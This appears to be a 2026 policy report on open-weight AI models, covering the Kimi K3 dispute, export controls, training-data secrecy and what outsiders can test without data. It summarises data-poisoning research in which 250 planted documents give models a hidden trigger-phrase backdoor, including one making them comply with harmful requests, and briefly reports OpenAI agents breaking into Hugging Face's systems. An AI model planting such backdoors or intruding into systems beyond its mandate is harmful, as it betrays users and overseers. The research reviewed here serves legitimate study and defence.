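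In *A year to fix security*, the programmer jyn argues that time is running out for Project Glasswing and for Daybreak, OpenAI's programme that gives defenders access to its strongest models. jyn thinks AI can find and repair dangerous flaws fast enough, and that the hard part is getting the repairs onto people's machines. Epoch's Firefox results support this. Attackers can also use each published fix to locate the flaw it repairs, so defenders who find flaws faster than users can install the repairs may give attackers more flaws to exploit. The best use of a few months may therefore be to shorten the time between publishing a fix and installing it.

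In a July 2026 post for Anthropic, Dario Amodei worried that a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon, while producing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case. If he is right, a lag of four or seven months would hardly matter in biology. He thought developers should test for such differences between attack and defence before release instead of assuming that openness favours the defender.

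### Why Hugging Face used a Chinese model

The best example for supporters of open weights is Hugging Face's response after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. The company wanted to use AI to investigate the attack, but hosted models blocked the work, so it turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run itself. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the model helped Hugging Face defend itself.

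An investigator has to work out what malicious code does, and a safeguard may not be able to distinguish this from planning an attack. With an open-weight model, a company under attack doesn't need a developer's permission, and it can keep the details of the break-in on its own machines. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says the systems that stopped this attack can protect against millions more.

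Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities, told The Next Web that this is overstated. He argues that hospitals can't change their methods in a week, as criminal groups can. He is right about hospitals, since few have staff who could use a downloaded model to investigate a break-in. But Hugging Face did need a model without the usual restrictions. A closed developer could meet that need by approving investigators in advance and relaxing the safeguards for them, as Anthropic did for its Glasswing partners. This would work only if victims of an attack could get approval in time.

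The attack also weakens the claim that closed models are safe because nobody can download them. The agents broke into another company even though OpenAI still held the weights of the models they ran on.

### The argument over Kimi K3

In mid-July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 and said it would release the weights at the end of the month. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes alarm in Silicon Valley at a downloadable model that came close to the performance of American frontier models at a fraction of the cost.

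US officials were already uneasy about Chinese models. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that in 2025 the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese developers to the Entity List, which would have required American companies to get a licence before using their models. After Moonshot released K3, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of an Anthropic model, a technique called distillation.

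On 24 July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", an open letter that urged Washington not to restrict open-weight models. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* names Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir and Hugging Face among the first signatories. It notes that none of the 25 sold access to a closed frontier model, and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were absent from the list.

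OpenAI's absence was unsurprising, because two days earlier Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had reported that OpenAI and Anthropic shared a position on the risks. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, was among the critics who said that closer scrutiny of open models could amount to regulatory capture, in which large companies use safety rules to keep out competitors. But OpenAI and Google signed over the weekend. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) says this left Anthropic alone in defending a business model that all three companies still depended on. By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed, including Amazon and SpaceX.

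*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter published by Microsoft, first makes an economic case. It argues that start-ups, universities and public bodies can build on an open-weight model without training their own or paying frontier prices for every task. Competition lowers costs and spreads the gains, and customers don't become dependent on one supplier. The signatories ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power and to invest in shared datasets and testing tools.

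Supporters of releasing weights concede that a developer loses control of them, and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. They argue that defenders need models as capable as those of attackers, and that many independent researchers will find flaws a single company would miss. They add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on only a few of them makes a failure in any one more damaging.

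Amodei did not sign the letter. He replied on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He agreed with the letter about competition and customers' control, but disagreed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that giving everyone access to strong capabilities necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

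His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build models more powerful than America's and use them for military superiority or repression. He thinks this danger is the same whether or not China publishes its weights, because the worst model might be one it trains in secret for its army and security services. He also worries about misuse of open models, but doubts that a ban on American businesses would help, since legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones planning attacks.

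Amodei also wants the United States to stop China from getting advanced chips and the equipment to make them, including through smuggling, and to act against industrial-scale distillation. He wants mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, with exemptions for weaker models from start-ups and universities. He admits that such testing would have to be worldwide to work, and thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons because they threaten it too.

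In *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, the journalist Masnick (2026) accuses Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes such models good. He thinks restrictions would backfire, because open-weight models may become basic infrastructure for software, as the Linux operating system did for the internet. If America limits them, he expects other people to build that infrastructure on Chinese models. He also finds it hard to accept complaints about copying from a company that paid authors a large settlement over a library of pirated books. People he consulted doubted that Moonshot could have trained K3 on Fable 5, which had been available to customers for less than three weeks in total before K3 appeared.

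Masnick is right that two of Amodei's measures would weaken Chinese open-weight models, but Amodei's stated aim is for China's best models to fall further behind, whether or not anyone can download them. Mandatory testing matters more to American developers of open models, and its effect depends on whether models are tested with their safeguards on or off, which Amodei doesn't specify. A closed model might pass with its safeguards on, because its developer can keep them on. The fair test for an open-weight model is with the safeguards off, since users can remove them. A rule that treats both kinds equally on paper could therefore stop the release of strong open models while allowing equally capable closed ones. That outcome would reflect a real difference in risk, but it would also give Anthropic a commercial advantage.

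On the other side, most of the letter's backers have business interests in open models, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. Microsoft and Google sell access to these models, and many signatories would like to reduce the market power of Anthropic and OpenAI. The article also cites a New York Times report that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models, even though OpenAI had signed the letter.

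According to that report, the White House preferred to ban particular Chinese models on security grounds instead of banning all of them. Selective bans require someone to test the models first, and CAISI's work on GLM-5.2 and K3 shows that the government can test them without the developer's help once the weights are public. But The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models before release covers certain closed frontier models and, so far, no open ones. The most cautious kind of review, before release, therefore applies to models that their developers could still withdraw afterward.

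### What bans and export controls can reach

*Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) examines what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether a government could carry it out. American law could stop companies in the United States from using a banned model, cloud providers from hosting it and websites from distributing it. But it couldn't erase copies that people had already downloaded or reach servers in countries that didn't cooperate. Law-abiding companies would therefore lose access to the model, while criminals could still get it from less convenient sources.

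A ban makes more sense as a way to protect institutions that rely on Chinese models. A hospital or power company might worry that the developer had trained its model to censor answers or to write insecure code in rare circumstances. Because these institutions are subject to domestic law, a rule about which models they use could reduce that risk, though it wouldn't stop a criminal abroad from running the same model.

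Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work, but only if applied at the right points. A letter like the one Anthropic received would have to reach an American open-weight developer before it published the model. Washington has even less control over what a Chinese developer publishes, but it can make training harder by restricting the supply of chips, which is why Amodei puts chip controls first. These controls act slowly, though, and don't affect models that are already public.

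Some legislators would rather compete with Chinese open models than forbid them. GigaLaw's *Senator Urges Trump to Encourage 'Open-Weight AI Models'* reports that Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, asked the Trump administration for incentives to develop American open-weight models and for ways to limit dependence on Chinese ones. He also wanted to make it harder for the Chinese developers to use American semiconductors.

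The Open-Source AI Leadership Act takes a similar approach. It was introduced in the House of Representatives on 27 August (PolicySoup, *H.R. 10152*, 2026). Its sponsor, Rep. Gabe Evans (2026), announced on 1 September that a subcommittee of the Energy and Commerce Committee had passed it, sending it to the full committee. Other AI bills were moving slowly at the time. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, quotes Representative Sam Liccardo as saying on 17 September that he hadn't yet seen a serious AI bill come to the floor.

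The Act would direct the Commerce Department to identify what discourages people from adopting American open models and to develop policies that help those models compete. The department would also have to assess leading models from foreign adversaries for censorship, weak safeguards, risks to personal data and help with weapons, and publish the findings with a comparison to American models. Evans describes no equivalent safety assessment of the American models the department would promote, although their developers couldn't recall them either.

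## Why do developers keep training data secret?

In 2025 Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta released the weights of their flagship models but disclosed little about the data behind them. Most developers of closed models disclosed even less. Companies and their critics give five main reasons for this secrecy: competition, copyright claims, personal data, contracts with data sellers, and security. Several are good reasons to keep a corpus private but much weaker reasons to withhold a general description of it.

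### How little companies disclose

The broadest measure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, from which Islam and Zaman took their criteria. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. The average was about 41, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14.

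Twenty of the indicators concern training data. Twelve cover how the company acquired it, including the largest sources of public, licensed, user-generated and synthetic data, and what the company paid for licences. Three cover how the company processed the data. The other five cover its size, its languages, its subjects, whether any outsider has access to it, and whether the description is detailed enough for someone to replicate the data.

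| | Acquiring data (out of 12) | Properties of data (out of 5) | Whole index (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **IBM** | 12 | 5 | 95 |
| **Writer** | 7 | 2 | 72 |
| **AI21 Labs** | 11 | 0 | 66 |
| **Anthropic** | 3 | 0 | 46 |
| **Google** | 4 | 0 | 41 |
| **Amazon** | 2 | 0 | 39 |
| **OpenAI** | 1 | 0 | 35 |
| **DeepSeek** | 2 | 1 | 32 |
| **Meta** | 4 | 1 | 31 |
| **Alibaba** | 2 | 1 | 26 |
| **Mistral** | 0 | 0 | 18 |
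| **Midjourney** | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| **xAI** | 0 | 0 | 14 |

On average, companies earned 31 per cent of the points for data acquisition and 15 per cent of the points for data properties. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba each earned their single point in the second column by disclosing the size of their data. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) adds that only IBM described its data well enough for outside researchers to replicate it, and only IBM gave outsiders such as auditors access to it.

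The fall from 58 to 41 overstates the change in companies' behaviour, because the test became harder. Only nine indicators stayed the same from 2024 to 2025. Wan and colleagues adapted another 36 from old ones and wrote 55 new ones, and they scored four companies for the first time. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of companies that agreed to submit reports also fell, to 30 per cent of those approached from 74 per cent the year before. The researchers had to compile reports for six companies from public documents, and may have missed things those companies would have told them.

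The details that individual companies have stopped disclosing are better evidence of a decline in transparency. For example, AI21 Labs said in 2024 that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens, but gave no figure for its 2025 model.

### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

Leading developers used to publish much more about their training data. In 2020, OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, listed the model's data sources and the share of training that each received.

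| Source | Tokens available | Share of training | Average passes through the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Common Crawl, filtered** | 410 billion | 60% | 0.44 |
| **WebText2 (pages linked from Reddit)** | 19 billion | 22% | 2.9 |
| **Books1** | 12 billion | 8% | 1.9 |
| **Books2** | 55 billion | 8% | 0.43 |
| **English Wikipedia** | 3 billion | 3% | 3.4 |

The paper also outlined how OpenAI had filtered Common Crawl by keeping pages that resembled a set of better-written texts and removing near-duplicates, which reduced 45 terabytes of compressed text to 0.57 terabytes. But the paper didn't explain what was in the book datasets, Books1 and Books2, and authors who later sued OpenAI alleged that some of the books came from pirate libraries.

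In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI said only that it had trained the model on public data, such as internet text, and licensed data. It declined to describe how it had built the dataset, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models, and did not mention copyright. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time and that he considered training data a form of technology.

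Other companies now give similar answers. Anthropic told Wan and colleagues that information was proprietary for 27 of the 100 indicators. Google declined to disclose information for 30, but gave more specific reasons for some, which makes its answers easier to test.

### What a competitor could learn

A competitor that obtained a whole corpus could train on it immediately, without paying to collect and clean the text. It would learn much less from a list of the sources, their proportions or the filtering method, though some of these are more valuable than others.

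A list of sources is usually the least valuable information about training data to keep secret. Every developer knows about Common Crawl and Wikipedia. A competitor that knew only that GPT-3 was trained on Common Crawl could have started with the same 45 terabytes as OpenAI, but would not have known which 1 per cent or so to keep. A source is worth hiding when other developers have overlooked it and could copy or bid for it, as might happen with an archive of engineering manuals.

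A competitor can learn more from the mixture, meaning the share of training data that comes from each source, than from a list of the sources alone. GPT-3's training made almost eight times as many passes through Wikipedia as through Common Crawl, which suggests that OpenAI thought Wikipedia's text was much more useful. Developers can look for good proportions by training small models on different mixtures and comparing the results, so a competitor that knows the mixture can skip some of those experiments. But the best proportions also depend on how each developer has cleaned its sources and what it wants the model to do.

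The filtering recipe is probably the most valuable of the three, because competitors can apply it to public web pages they already have. IBM told Wan and colleagues that its Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million to build, including $4 million for processing data and $2 million for the final pretraining run. A competitor with the recipe would still have to pay for the processing, but could skip much of the trial and error. If developers had to publish such work, they would have less reason to invest in it. The law protects trade secrets for this reason, and xAI has sued over a Californian disclosure law on the same ground.

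Competition is a good reason for a developer to withhold its cleaned corpus and the details of how it was made. But it can't be the whole explanation, since Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek released weights that competitors could use immediately. They may have thought their data would help rivals build the next model, or had other reasons to hide it.

IBM also disclosed everything the index asks about data and still sells its models. It sells mainly to businesses, and Wan and colleagues suggest that these customers want to know what data a model was trained on because they take on some of its risks. IBM even points out in its advertising that some other models were trained on pirated data. But IBM had less to lose than OpenAI or Anthropic because its models are not at the frontier.

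### Copying a model without seeing its data

Keeping training data secret doesn't stop competitors from distilling a model, which means training their own model on its answers. They don't need to know what the original model was trained on, because its answers already reflect some of what it learned.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill Claude, meaning to train their own models on its answers. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges and attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The questions focused on Claude's strengths, such as programming, reasoning and using software tools.

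Anthropic says that DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning that could have led to a finished answer, which would give another model worked examples to learn from. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, so that the grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

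Anthropic made these accusations against its competitors and used them to argue for export controls on chips. TechInformed reported at the time that none of the three had responded publicly. Just Security reports that OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek to a committee of the US House of Representatives. Even if the figures are right, they measure only how many answers the developers collected, and it is hard to tell how much those answers improved their models.

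The answers were too few to replace a pretraining corpus. If they averaged 1,000 tokens each, 16 million of them would contain 16 billion tokens, about a thousandth of the 15 trillion used to train Apertus. They would be more useful in post-training, where a smaller number of good examples can teach a model particular skills. Keeping a corpus secret still forces competitors to assemble their own pretraining data, but it does little to protect skills that customers can see in the model's answers. Looking for fraudulent accounts would protect a developer against this kind of copying better than hiding the names of its sources.

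### Copyright claims

Wan and colleagues think that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from being open about their data. Such lawsuits can be expensive. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued Anthropic in 2024 for copying books to train Claude. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that the training was fair use, an exception in American copyright law, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book for roughly 500,000 books. American law allows up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, so in theory Anthropic could have owed about $75 billion.

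The book authors who sued Anthropic initially relied on the company's acknowledgment that it had used the Pile, which had included a collection of pirated books. They learned of much larger downloads from pirate libraries only during the lawsuit, when Anthropic had to hand over evidence.

Fear of liability explains well why developers keep training data secret. Suppose a developer would have to pay $1.5 billion if authors could prove what it had copied, and that publishing its sources would raise the chance of this from 20 to 80 per cent. Secrecy would then save the developer $900 million on average and cost the authors the same amount. The public gains nothing from this, so it's a poor justification for secrecy. The public may even be worse off, because developers have less reason to pay for books if they are unlikely to get caught using pirated ones.

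A better argument for secrecy is that the law is uncertain. Courts may disagree about which uses are fair, and a developer that has done nothing wrong can still spend a lot defending itself. If only one company publishes its sources, it will attract lawsuits that its competitors avoid, which is a good reason not to go first. But a rule requiring every company to disclose would remove that disadvantage, and legislators could reduce the uncertainty by settling which uses are lawful.

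Copyright gives developers one legitimate reason to withhold a corpus, though not a list of its titles, since the right to train on a work may not include the right to distribute it.

### Personal data

Web pages contain names, addresses and medical details, sometimes posted by someone other than the person concerned. If a developer published its corpus, these details would be easier to search and would remain available after the original pages had gone. Conversations with chatbots are even more sensitive, because the users never meant to publish them. Privacy is a strong reason to withhold these conversations but a weaker reason to withhold ordinary web text, since a developer can remove many personal details first, as the makers of Apertus did.

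In Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, Google says that disclosing training data in detail could also help people attack a model to extract private information. An attacker who knows that a document was in the training data can give the model the document's opening lines and see whether it supplies the rest. A detailed list of the data would make it easier to choose which documents to try. But attackers can already try pages from the open web, and a developer should prevent its model from reciting private details regardless.

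Secrecy can also harm the people it is supposed to protect, because they can't find out whether a corpus contains information about them. Wan and colleagues found that the privacy policies of companies including Alibaba, Amazon, Google, Meta and xAI don't explain whether or how the company removes users' data from its training corpus when they ask for it to be deleted. A company could explain this without revealing anyone's personal information.

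### Contracts with data sellers

A newspaper that licenses its archive for training will not want the developer to publish the articles, because other developers could then use them without paying. Contracts are therefore a good reason to withhold licensed material. Buyers and sellers may also want to keep the price private, because disclosing it could weaken their position in other negotiations.

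Hiding the seller's name is harder to defend, because journalists have already reported many of these deals, including one between Google and Reddit. Yet IBM was the only company in the index to disclose its licensed sources. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives OpenAI's full answer about licensed sources as "Not disclosed".

The index also allows for confidential contracts. A company can earn the point for describing what it pays for data by stating that its contracts forbid disclosure. Google did not earn the point because it said only that it does not publicly disclose the information. It may have had such contracts, but it would have lost little by saying so.

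Even when a contract forbids disclosure, the developer agreed to that clause and may have asked for it. Developers could negotiate contracts that let them name the seller but not the price. A law that required them to name their sellers would make this easier, because no other developer could then promise a seller more secrecy.

### Security

Google's main security argument is that disclosure would make data poisoning easier. In data poisoning, someone plants material in the training data to give a model a hidden fault or behaviour. An attacker who knew which websites a developer collects, when it collects them and how it filters them could place harmful text where it was likely to end up in the training data. Google also refuses to name its sources of new human-written data, saying that detailed reporting would give attackers "a roadmap". For instance, an attacker who knew which contractor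 wrote the examples could try to get a job there.

This is a reasonable argument for withholding exact addresses, collection dates and filtering rules. Secrecy protects the largest sources less, because attackers can already assume that a developer uses Wikipedia and popular programming sites. The argument also doesn't apply to much of the information the index covers. Knowing that 5 per cent of a corpus is in Spanish would hardly help anyone poison it. Google gave no reason for withholding the size and languages of its data.

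Google also cited security in response to the index's question about whether any independent organisation had direct access to the data. A company can earn the point for that question by naming one such organisation, which would give an attacker very little information about where to plant text. Publishing data that included hazardous biological material would create a different danger, but a developer could withhold that material and publish the rest.

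Google and Anthropic both disclose, in general terms, measures they take to stop people from stealing their models' weights. Wan and colleagues think companies can do this with little or no loss of security. Developers should be able to describe their training data in general terms too.

### What these reasons justify withholding

The reasons apply differently to a full corpus and to a general summary of it.

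| | Does it justify withholding the corpus? | Does it justify withholding even a summary? |
|---|---|---|
| **Competition** | Yes, especially if cleaning it was expensive | No, though a developer might leave out an unusual source |
| **Copyright liability** | No, though the developer may have no right to distribute the works | No |
| **Personal data** | Yes, for private material and details it cannot reliably remove | No |
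| **Contracts** | Yes, for licensed material | No, though prices can stay private |
| **Security** | Partly, where publication would help attackers or spread dangerous material | No, if the summary omits details useful to attackers |

Google has come closest to arguing that even a summary could be dangerous. It told Wan and colleagues that competitors could work out its methods by combining exact figures for computing power with the model's size, its architecture and a summary of its training data. This argument deserves some weight, because harmless facts can reveal more together than separately. But Google was explaining why it withheld the computing figures, and it could keep those private and still publish a summary.

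Google's July 2026 description of Gemini's training data explains what the company's crawlers are for and gives Gemini 3 Pro's knowledge cutoff date (Google, 2026). This shows that a leading company can publish a general account of its data, although such an account may be safe to publish partly because it contains so little that competitors and authors can use.

It is harder to decide whether developers should publish a full list of sources. Authors could use the list to check whether a company had trained on their work, but competitors might also find an archive they had missed, and an attacker might use it to choose a website to target. These risks are much greater for some sources than for others, so a developer could withhold the names of the sensitive sources, say how much of the corpus those sources make up, and publish the rest of the list.

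## What can outsiders not check without the training data?

Even with a good summary of a model's training data, researchers, authors and regulators may still want to know whether a high test score is genuine, whether somebody planted a fault, what private text the model can repeat, or whether a particular document was in the data. They can test the finished model for all of these, with mixed success. Much of the evidence on how well such tests work comes from the few models whose developers published their training data, because researchers can check the results against the data.

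### Did the model train on the test questions?

A benchmark is supposed to measure how a model handles problems that weren't in its training data. If the questions were in that data, the model may recall the answers instead. This is called train-test overlap, and it can happen without any cheating. Developers may scrape questions that test-makers have posted online, or both may draw on the same public pages. Developers may also store the questions that testers send to a model and train the next one on them.

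*Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) examined 30 models. For nine of them, the developer had released the training data or published usable figures on overlap. Either was enough to meet a minimum standard. A year later, Wan and colleagues found that none of the 13 companies they scored disclosed overlap adequately.

A researcher who has the training data can search it directly for test questions. The usual filters look for shared runs of text, such as 13 words in a row, so they miss reworded questions. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for reworded questions in the data behind Olmo 3, one of the fully open OLMo models from Ai2. They converted each piece of text in all of its post-training data and 1 per cent of its pretraining data into an embedding,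 a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. For each test question, they then gave another language model the closest training items and asked whether learning to solve each item would be enough to solve the question.

They found at least one such duplicate for 76 per cent of the problems in CodeForces, a test of competitive programming, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises. When they checked the judging model against 190 pairs they had labelled by hand, it missed more duplicates than it wrongly flagged, so the true figures are probably higher. The best standard filter removed only 6.5 per cent of the CodeForces duplicates.

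They also found that the data for reinforcement learning contained exact copies of at least 49.5 per cent of the questions in ZebraLogic, a logic test whose results the Olmo developers had reported. The developers had taken the problem seriously. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a new method they built to remove test questions from the data for an earlier stage of training, and they corrected the ZebraLogic error after publication. If a developer that kept its data secret made the same mistake, outsiders could not find the copies.

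To measure the effect on scores, Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the questions in MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories. Its accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points both on those questions and on the other half, which it had not trained on. When duplicates made up only four in 10,000 training items, roughly the rate the researchers had estimated for real data, scores on the other half still rose by 10 to 11 points. Accuracy on a related test stayed flat, although Olmo 3 did little better than chance on that test to begin with.

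Without the training data, outsiders have to guess whether a model was trained on the questions used to test it. Zhang and colleagues describe three methods. A tester can give the model the start of a test question and see whether it completes it, check whether it assigns suspiciously high probabilities to unusual words, or check whether it assigns a higher probability to the questions in their published order than in other orders. All three methods depend on assumptions about how the developer trained the model, and a developer could defeat them by training the model not to reveal what it has memorised.

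A simpler approach is to write new questions. OpenAI reported strong results for GPT-4 on Codeforces problems and said it had found no contamination. Zhang and colleagues cite a later check in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten problems from before 2021 and none of the more recent ones. Ten problems is a very small sample, but anyone could run this check without seeing OpenAI's data. However, if training on reworded questions also raises scores on unseen questions from the same benchmark, as the MuSR result suggests, new questions in the same style may also produce inflated scores.

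### Did somebody plant a fault?

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether data poisoning is practical against large models, where a few bad pages might get lost among billions of good ones. In the largest experiment of its kind at the time, researchers from Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data to make a model produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a certain trigger phrase.

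Poisoning the training data with 250 documents worked at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them. For a model with 13 billion weights, the poisoned text was 0.00016 per cent of the training data. Souly and colleagues got a similar result in post-training, where the planted fault made a model comply with harmful requests. Further training on clean data slowly weakened a fault of this kind.

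Producing gibberish is a crude fault, and the number 250 may not hold for frontier models, which may be much larger than 13 billion weights. Still, the experiment undermines the assumption that a bigger corpus is safer. It also shows why outsiders can't rely on ordinary tests, since the poisoned models behaved normally without the trigger phrase, which a tester would have to guess.

Access to the data would help most after something had gone wrong. If a user noticed that an odd phrase made a model misbehave, anyone with the corpus could search for the phrase, find the documents containing it and learn where they came from. With a closed corpus, only the developer can do this, and the developer may want to conceal the cause, for example if an executive had planted a hidden loyalty. Finding the documents beforehand would be much harder, because an inspector wouldn't know what the poisoned text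 looked like and there might be very little of it. In the 13-billion-weight model's data, about one token in 620,000 was poisoned.

### Which books can a model repeat?

Models can memorise some of their training text and reproduce it word for word. Outsiders can test for this if they have a copy of the text. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers are known to have used.

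They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated how likely it was to continue with exactly the next 50. If p₁ is the probability of the first correct token, p₂ the probability of the second once the first is in place, and so on, the probability of the whole passage is

p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀.

This probability is normally tiny. Even a model that gave every correct token a 90 per cent chance would reproduce the passage only about once in 200 attempts. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as memorised if its probability was at least 0.1 per cent, which requires an average of about 87 per cent per token. They repeated the calculation every ten characters until the end of the book.

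Two tests checked whether the method raised false alarms. One used books published after the models' training had ended, and the other used Phi 4, a Microsoft model whose developers had not used whole copyrighted books. Almost nothing passed the threshold except copyright notices and famous quotations, which a model could have learned from other sources.

The next table gives the share of two books that lay within passages a model would reproduce at least once in 100 attempts. The training data for all three models included both books.

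| | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.1 70B** | 90.89% | 0.38% |
| **Llama 1 65B** | 25.48% | 0.27% |
| **Pythia 12B** | 0.40% | 0.34% |

Researchers got Llama 3.1 70B to write out almost an entire Harry Potter book, starting from the first few words. The model had memorised only about 0.6 per cent of randomly chosen passages from Books3, so an average would have hidden how much of Harry Potter it had memorised.

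Authors can therefore sometimes prove, without the developer's help, that a model learned from their work. Cooper and colleagues concluded from their tests alone that DeepSeek V1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 had very likely trained on at least parts of books in Books3. The method also works to some extent on closed models. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) got long near-verbatim passages of the same Harry Potter book from four of them. The longest passage was 9,070 words for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 821 words for GPT-4.1.

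But a failed extraction proves very little, as *Sandman Slim* shows. Its author, Richard Kadrey, sued Meta over Llama's training data, and the court ruled in Meta's favour. If he had relied on extraction alone, he would have found almost nothing, even though the book was in the corpus.

### Whose details can a model repeat?

Books are a fairly easy case, because a claimant can buy a copy and compare. But a tester can't tell just by looking at an email address whether it belongs to a real person or the model made it up. In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) measured the scale of this problem with the Pile, an open dataset that includes emails from the collapsed energy company Enron. They prompted GPT-Neo-1.3B, a small older model, 5,000 times with text such as requests to send an email. On average, it produced 1,632 different strings that looked like email addresses,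 only 27 of which matched real addresses in the Enron data.

Someone who could see only the output might have reported a leak 60 times too large. The count of 27 could also be too low, because the researchers checked addresses only against the Enron emails, not the rest of the Pile. Larger models leaked more. GPT-J-6B, which has six billion weights, produced an average of 374 real addresses when the researchers prompted it with only a blank email header.

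With the training data, Makhlouf and colleagues could also see whose addresses were at risk. Across all their tests, they recovered three of the 1,806 addresses that occurred once in the data, and 1,191 of the 4,422 that occurred 50 times or more. A developer could use this finding to decide which details to remove first, and a regulator with access to the corpus could check whether the developer had removed them.

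Maricato (2026), in *Leak It*, took 500 documents from the Pile that each contained an email address or telephone number. For each document, he gave the Pythia-6.9B model the text just before the address or number and sampled 32 continuations. He repeated the test with an unrelated opening to exclude details that the model might write in any context. For 83 documents, the model reproduced the exact address or number only after the original text. The rate was about three times higher in code than in prose.

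All these models are old and small by current standards, and their developers had not trained them to refuse requests for private details, so the results are weak evidence of how often a current chatbot leaks such details. Researchers would need the chatbot's training data to measure that properly.

### Was this document in the training data?

Most people who ask about a document want to know whether the developer used it in training, not whether the model can recite it. Membership inference is the attempt to answer this from the model's behaviour. It relies on models usually predicting text from their training data slightly better than other text. But some text, such as a standard contract, is easy to predict even if the model never trained on it, so a tester has to separate the effect of training from the effect of the text itself.

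Early methods seemed good at detecting whether a document was in a model's training data. Researchers often tested them by comparing documents from before a model's training ended with documents written later. But a program can often tell old documents from new ones by their vocabulary. On one popular benchmark of this kind, Maricato's simple word-counting program scored 0.97 without using a language model. The score is the chance of ranking a random training document above a random document from outside the training data, so guessing scores 0.5. In fairer tests on models of up to a billion weights, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, found that one of the strongest known methods scored below 0.7 in practical settings.

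A low score might mean that training on one document leaves no trace, or that the method fails to find the trace. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, could separate these explanations because Ai2 had published the data for OLMo 2 and the order in which the model trained on it. They repeated one 50-billion-token stage of its training, replacing a small part of the data with their own documents. They had 7,814 closely matched pairs of documents and included one from each pair, chosen at random. They could then compare the resulting model with Ai2's original, which had trained on nearly the same data but without those documents.

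Training once on a document new to the model did leave a trace, making that document easier to predict than its unused twin in 85 per cent of pairs. But the effect was too small and uneven to identify single documents. Even when the twin was available for comparison, a test that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the unused documents caught only 3.8 per cent of the used ones.

These error rates matter because most candidate documents will not have been in the training data. Suppose an organisation checks 100,000 documents, of which the developer used 200. The test would correctly flag about eight and wrongly flag about 1,000.

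An outsider has a much better chance of detecting that a developer used a whole collection, such as a newspaper's archive. The outsider pairs documents from the collection with similar ones that the developer certainly didn't use, and looks for an average difference. The last column of the table gives the number of pairs needed for an 80 per cent chance of detection.

| What the tester compares the model with | Score for single documents | Pairs needed for a collection |
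|---|---|---|
| **An earlier published version of the model** | 0.603 | 87 |
| **A model retrained on the same data in a different order** | 0.745 | 14 |
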